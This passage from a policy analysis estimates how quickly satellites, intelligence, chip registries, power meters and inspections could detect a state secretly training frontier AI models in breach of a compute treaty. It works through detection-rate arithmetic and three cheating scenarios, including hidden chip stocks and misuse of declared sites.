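| One visit a year, at a random time, to every building on a list, if a visit catches three cheaters in four | 0.063 | 16 months |
| A power meter at a declared site, at the 87% a day it reached in simulation against the best disguise | About 60 | Half a day |

The meter's detection rate is thousands of times the intelligence agencies' rate, but the two apply to different kinds of cheating. A meter in Memphis does not help find a converted factory. Rates can therefore be added only when they apply to the same kind of cheating. A government that means to cheat will choose the kind with the lowest total, so an agreement's strength depends on how well it monitors that kind.

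### How methods combine

Where several methods could expose the same effort, and one method's failure says nothing about the others, their finding rates add. Equivalently, the chance that the effort escapes is the product of its chances of escaping each method:

```
combined finding rate     m = m1 + m2 + m3 + ...
chance of escape          exp(−m × w) = (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × (1 − q3) × ...
```

Several weak methods can add up to strong monitoring if they are independent. A method that only just meets the deterrence threshold in Gan's example catches 32% of secret efforts. Six such methods would together catch 90% and miss 10%, which meets the 10% standard. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, though much of what they describe does not exist yet.

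The product rule overstates protection when one concealment defeats several methods. Figures from Koopmanschap and Barten illustrate this, although they use them to make a different point. A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters and usually needs cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd. But 43% of larger buildings have one, so a government that put the same chips in a corner of a large factory would have an innocent explanation for the towers. That would weaken both satellite and aircraft imagery, which show the same exterior, and electricity records, because many factories draw steady power day and night.

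Larger sites could be hidden in similar ways. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A military base with its own reactor and an underground hall could keep such a site out of grid records and satellite images.

To see what this does to the arithmetic, let s be the chance that a cheater finds one concealment that defeats every method at once:

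```
chance of escape  =  s  +  (1 − s) × (chance of escape if there is no such concealment)
```

The table gives the chance of detection when each method, taken alone, still catches 32% of efforts (arithmetic):

| Number of methods | Fully independent | s = 10% | s = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 61% |
| 6 | 90% | 83% | 72% |
| 12 | 99% | 90% | 75% |

The probability of detection can never exceed 1 − s, where s is the chance that a cheater finds a way to hide training from every detection method. If s were 25%, even a hundred methods would not meet the 10% standard, though they would easily meet the deterrence threshold. Shared weaknesses therefore matter most to governments that want assurance.

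The remedy is to add detection methods that fail for different reasons. A factory roof hides racks of chips from a satellite but not from the electrician who wires them. Baker and colleagues also suggest collecting information from suppliers, since data centers need many specialized components besides chips. Even if a project used stockpiled chips, suppliers could still report its order for the network switches to connect them.

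Methods can also work better together than the product rule implies. Satellite images of an ordinary-looking building may never be enough for a finding on their own, and inspectors with no idea where to go would take years to reach the right building. Each method makes the other more useful, which is why Baker and colleagues recommend satellite images especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

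### Published estimates of hidden computing power

Few published estimates exist of how much computing power a state could hide, and hardly any of how soon a rival would find it. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an official Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops (1,882 billion billion operations a second) with the Top500 list of supercomputers, which shows less than a six-thousandth of that. The gap does not measure hidden capacity, because Top500 is a voluntary ranking and a Chinese ministry announced the total publicly. If the ministry counts operations in the same number format as the H100's rating, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100s (arithmetic). That is close to the two million implied by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose median estimate for smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total.

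Four estimates bear on hidden capacity. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the cheater could pool all the chips for the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the estimate covers | H100-equivalents (published) | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 50 to 9 days |
| Chips that inspectors would miss under a strict treaty (MIRI) | 10,000 to 500,000 | 4 years to 29 days |
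| What a state might conceal if it tried (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 4 years to 145 days |
| Chips China could divert before a deal in 2029 (AI Futures Project) | Median 1.5 million | 10 days |

**Epoch AI's** estimate has the firmest evidence behind it. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself. Epoch then allows for smuggling that nobody caught. The low end of its range is about equal to the documented cases, so it would be right only if almost nothing had escaped notice. If the median of 660,000 is right, the public record covers about 45% of the smuggled chips. But journalists and prosecutors mostly learned who had sold the chips, whereas a treaty inspector would need to know where they are running. A state hiding a strategic project would also probably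 be more careful than smugglers trying to make money.

MIRI's range is a guess by one member of its technical governance team, with no calculation to support it. He says that nobody knows the real number. He adds that the stock of hidden chips would shrink as they wore out with use, but he knows of no good estimate of how fast.

**Koopmanschap and Barten's** range is a judgment too, and its lower end rests on Joshua Clymer's one small satellite test.

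The AI Futures Project made the only published estimate that models a deliberate effort to cheat on an agreement. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that Washington carries out its own policies competently. It gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range works out to 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median of 1.5 million includes chips that the other side would later find.

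The group's conclusion that cheating would fail depends on the secret project in its scenario having only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly one two-hundredth of what everyone else devotes to AI research. Astral Codex Ten links the estimate of more than a decade to the whole 1.5% of chips that inspectors would fail to locate, which works out to three million, six times as many. If the estimate holds only for 500,000, a project with the median amount would need less time. Members of the group had different intuitions about secret projects while writing, and they still call the uncertainty substantial.

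The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a successful secret project at under 10%, but does not say how much of that estimate depends on the chance of detection. If detection accounted for all of it over ten years, the detection rate would be 0.019 a month, the average wait would be more than four years, and the chance of detection in any 12 months would be 21% (arithmetic). Monitoring that is good enough for Plan A, where the cheater needs a decade, could therefore fail to deter a cheater in Gan's example, who needs a year. The group is very confident that no secret project would survive to 2040, but partly because it expects better technology by then, including lie detectors that work.

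### Three ways to cheat

The cases below compare today's means of detection (satellites, espionage, leaks and commercial records) with a full inspection agreement. A full agreement would add a chip registry, meters and inspectors at declared sites, short-notice visits elsewhere, protected interviews with staff, overflights and access to electricity records.

The times in the table are calculated assuming an immediate response, while the verdicts are judgments. The new site takes 24 months to build and 145 days to train the example model. The hidden stock has one year, in which 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about a quarter of the example run. The table assumes that this is enough for a project that starts from its country's best existing model. The declared site uses 100,000 of its H100-equivalents for the example run.

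| Case | Time available | Longest average wait: deterrence / 10% standard | Today's means | Full inspection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site, 100,000 H100-equivalents | 29 months | 75 / 13 months | Probably deterrence. The 10% standard is guesswork | Probably both, if the chips are new |
| Hidden stock of 10,000 | 12 months | 31 / 5 months | Probably neither | Plausibly deterrence. The 10% standard is guesswork |
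| Misuse of a declared site | 5 months | 12 / 2 months | Neither | Probably both where large training is banned. Guesswork where it is allowed |

#### A newly built site

Construction takes so long that even slow monitoring has a chance of detecting it. At the historical rate for secret weapons programs, outsiders would find 24% of such projects within 29 months (arithmetic), a little under the 32% needed for deterrence in Gan's example. But that history includes laboratories and centrifuge halls that used far less power than 130 MW. On the other reading of the record, outsiders found five of the seven programs before they were usable, which is well above the threshold. Today's satellites and spies therefore probably deter this kind of cheating, if governments have payoffs like those in the example.

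The 10% standard requires eight times the historical detection rate, and no public evidence shows that current detection methods achieve this. A chip registry could, because random checks would almost certainly expose the diversion of 100,000 registered chips long before the training run finished.

The registry fails if the state filled the site with chips it hid before signing. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but the AI Futures Project thinks China could divert many more. If the chance of a hidden stock that large is above 10%, and the site is disguised well enough to evade every other means of detection, the agreement misses the stricter standard however thorough the registry is.

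A state could also finish construction before it signed, leaving only the 145-day training run to detect. Deterrence would then require an average wait for detection of 12 months instead of 75, and the construction stage, when satellites are most useful, would already be over.

#### A hidden stock of 10,000

This stock is at the bottom of MIRI's range, so even the institute that designed the strictest treaty expects inspectors to miss at least about this many chips. Detection would have to come from the chips' use. At the historical rate, the chance of a finding within a year is only 11%.

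A full agreement could add several modest sources of detection. If 85 people know enough to expose the project, and rewards and asylum give each a 0.5% chance a year of doing so, that adds 0.035 findings a month. If the site is one of 1,000 suspicious buildings, inspectors visit 20 of them a month at random, and a visit to the site has a 75% chance of exposing the project, that adds another 0.015 a month. With the historical rate of 0.0096, the total is 0.060 a month. The average wait would then be 17 months and the chance of a finding within a year 51% (arithmetic on assumed inputs), which would secure deterrence in Gan's example.

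To meet the 10% standard, inspectors would have to visit almost 200 of the 1,000 buildings every month, and their list would have to include the right building. Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence about factories suggests that it might not. The three rates are also not based on measurements of AI projects. Scher and Thiergart expect that spying, leaks and interviews could be put to use in under a year, but nobody has measured how often these methods would succeed against a team of 85 trusted people.

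The conclusion also depends on the assumption that one year of training is enough. If the project needed the full example run and nobody else improved the algorithms, training on 10,000 chips would take four years. The historical detection rate alone would then give a 37% chance of detecting the project in time, and today's detection methods might deter it after all.

#### Misuse of a declared site

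Satellites do not help detect a secret run at a declared site. That leaves spies and insiders, who would have a 4 or 5% chance of detecting it in the 145 days, calculated from the historical rate.

This is the easiest of the three cases under a full agreement, at least at sites where large-scale training is banned. If each day were an independent test, a power meter would need to catch only 1.6% of cheaters a day to meet the 10% standard over the run, and in simulation it caught at least 87%. Its daily detection rate could be 50 times lower in practice and still meet the standard.

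But the days are not independent, because a disguise that works against the meter on Monday will probably work on Tuesday. So 145 days of monitoring may amount to little more than one test of the disguise. If a cheater had a 15% chance of finding a disguise that always worked against the meter, the meter alone would fall short of the standard. Adding a check that fails for other reasons, such as repeating part of the reported work on trusted chips, would reduce the chance of escape to 7.5% if it caught half of those cheaters. Cameras would also have to cover the building, because a declared data center could contain hidden rooms with undeclared chips, as Baker and colleagues warn.

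The largest sites could finish training before sanctions or a diplomatic challenge could take effect. Colossus 2, for instance, would need only 13 days for the example run. Inspectors would therefore need authority to cut the power themselves.

Sites that are legally allowed to train large models are much harder to judge, because a secret job on 1% of Colossus 2 could pass for ordinary background work. Such a job would be about as large as the hidden stock in the previous case. No published test has shown that inspectors can account for more than 99% of a site's computing.
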